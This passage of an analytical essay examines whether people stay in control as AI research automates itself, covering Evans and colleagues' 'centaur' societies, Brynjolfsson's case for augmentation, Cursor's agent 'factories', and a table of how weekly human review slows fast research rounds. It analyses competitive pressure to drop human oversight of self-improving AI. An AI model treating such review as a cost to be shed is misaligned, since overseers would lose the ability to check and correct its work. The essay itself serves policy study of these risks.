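Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas go further than Drexler in rejecting the picture of a single self-improving machine (*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, *Science*, 2026). They expect the next intelligence explosion to be social and to include people. In their view, earlier explosions came from new ways of combining minds, not from better brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate work beyond any member's lifetime.

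They find a similar pattern inside AI models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. In two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, an earlier study co-written by two of the three authors found passages resembling a debate, with questions and corrections from different points of view. The models were more accurate when the researchers strengthened this behaviour. Nobody had trained the models to debate, but the behaviour became more common with training that rewarded only correct answers.

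Evans and colleagues conclude that the way to more powerful AI is to build richer societies of people and AI agents. They call these groups centaurs, after the human-computer teams in chess. One person might direct many agents, or one AI might serve many people. They want institutions with defined roles, like those of judge and jury in a courtroom, and AI systems that check other AI systems. They write that "humans remain in the loop".

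The argument that intelligence is social is stronger than the argument that people will remain part of a society of agents. If a single model can produce a useful debate by itself, such a society may not need human members. Evans and colleagues partly predict that people will participate and partly propose designing for it, but they do not explain why companies would keep people involved when leaving them out could save time.

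People could also be part of the loop without controlling it. Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of agents and eventually trillions. One trillion agents would be 125 for each person, and someone who divided an eight-hour day equally among them could give each less than four minutes. People could end up like the Sumerian scribe in the article, who kept the grain accounts without controlling the whole system or understanding what it did for the economy.

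The explosion they describe does not have to be a runaway either. The article describes a change in how minds are organised and does not estimate how strong the self-improvement loop would be. Its authors use the term "explosion" very broadly, since they say that in a sense it is already here. Their main contribution to the question is to show that a large gain in intelligence could come from a system that includes people. Whether those people would slow it down, steer it or have no influence over it depends on the institutions that the authors want others to design.

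### The economic case for augmentation

In *The Turing Trap*, a 2022 essay, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that researchers and businesses put too much effort into AI that imitates people and too little into AI that lets them do new things. Workers lose bargaining power when a machine can imitate and replace them, but if it augments them instead, they remain indispensable and can insist on a share of what it produces.

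He also thinks augmentation has more to offer than automation. Suppose an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, including herding, pottery and weaving. People would have had plenty of pots and tunics without working, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from new products and abilities, not from making the old things more cheaply.

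If Brynjolfsson is right, part of the advantage Gwern expects agents to have comes from rules that people could change. A company may automate a job because taxes fall more heavily on wages than capital, or because its owners keep the savings, even when a tool for its workers would create more value overall. Different taxes or stronger bargaining rights for workers could then shift investment towards augmentation.

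The Greek example is less persuasive for research, because automated inventors could have produced the vaccines, while automated weavers would have produced only more cloth. An AI that imitates a researcher can also make new things, and a company could run as many copies as its chips allowed. Brynjolfsson was writing about wages and the distribution of power across the economy, not AI laboratories, where the case for imitation is unusually strong. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before most other work, partly because automating it would give a company a major competitive edge.

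### What companies with this aim have built

Some companies first said they aimed to augment people. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, set out to create a "human-AI programmer", an engineer and an AI that together would be far more effective than any engineer alone. By 2026 Truell was describing Cursor as a way for developers to build a "factory" of agents that makes their software. Programmers at the company who work this way let agents write almost all of their code. They divide up problems, start several agents at once, review the results and give feedback.

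This still counts as augmentation, but a programmer who reads every altered line can notice a security hole that would never appear in a video of the finished program. There is also more to review. Cursor (2026) reports that since the first week of January, AI edits per developer have nearly tripled and the median size of a set of changes has more than doubled. If a reviewer spends as long on each set as before, each line gets less than half the attention. The company presents these figures as evidence that developers are shipping more, but the figures measure activity in its own product, not the value of the software.

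Cursor's engineers are also repeating Engelbart's experiment by using their own tool to build its next version. Truell expected agents that work alone for hours to do the vast majority of software development by early 2027. He did not say how much faster Cursor was improving.

Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati launched in 2025, has kept closer to the idea of AI as a tool. It said it wanted AI to work with people and not only by itself. Its first product, Tinker, appeared in October 2025 and lets researchers adapt existing language models. They choose the data and write the training method, and the company runs the chips. The researchers still make the judgements, but many of them build AI, so a tool that speeds up their work contributes directly to the self-improvement loop. A company's stated aim of augmenting people is therefore weak evidence of whether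 its product will speed up AI progress.

Assistants can also gather examples that help automate their users' work. A programmer's decision to accept, reject or repair a suggestion is a record of human judgement. In 2025 Cursor described training its autocomplete on whether users accepted or rejected its suggestions. AI companies are especially well placed to do this with research because, as Chan and colleagues note, they have unmatched data on their own workflows and the expertise to interpret it. Later agents can learn more from researchers who are better at correcting the current ones.

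### The price of a reviewer

Drexler gives the best reason to expect people to keep making the most important decisions. Competition may force companies and armies to let machines make quick tactical choices, as in trading or missile defence. But they rarely make strategic decisions, and for those quality matters more than speed. An AI that could choose an excellent strategy could also offer several excellent options. A person could choose among them without losing much time, and would remain accountable for the choice. Drexler adds that a leader in a hurry could make "a quick, gut choice" from the list. That leader would still be accountable but would exercise little judgement, because the AI would have decided what was on the list.

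Decisions inside a research loop are more frequent, so the delay adds up. Suppose that two laboratories improve their AI by 5 per cent in each round of research. One of them adds a week of human review to every round, and the other adds none. The table shows how much the reviewed rounds would have to gain for the first laboratory to keep up:

| Research time per round | Rounds a year without review | Rounds a year with review | Gain needed in each reviewed round |
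|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 4.3 | 4 | 5.4% |
| 4 weeks | 13 | 10.4 | 6.3% |
| 1 week | 52 | 26 | 10.3% |
| 1 day | 364 | 45.5 | 48% |

When a round takes twelve weeks, review is worthwhile if the reviewers catch a few mistakes or suggest a slightly better direction, but when a round takes a day, they have to make each round more than nine times as productive to justify the wait. The reviewers are just as good at their jobs, but the delay they add matters more because everything else is faster. The laboratory could start the next round during the review, but it would have to discard some work whenever the reviewers found a serious fault.

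This makes it hard for one company to maintain a limit it sets only for itself. Karnofsky anticipated a similar objection, that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe AI, so the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. But this reply treats people who build agents as exceptional, whereas the spread of coding agents since 2023 involved ordinary companies and customers, most of whom were trying to save time.

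If a rule required review at every laboratory, review would put a laboratory at much less of a competitive disadvantage. Medicine shows that such a rule can work, at least where an authority enforces it. Drexler notes that laws and institutional rules already require human oversight of experiments on patients, and he counts that oversight as part of the task. AI research generally has no similar requirement. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify what companies must report.

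Requiring a week of review in every round of improvement would slow progress but would not rule out acceleration. The rule would also have to last, because while it was in force, companies could train the AI on the reviewers' corrections. If the rule then lapsed, companies could replace the reviewers more easily than when it began.
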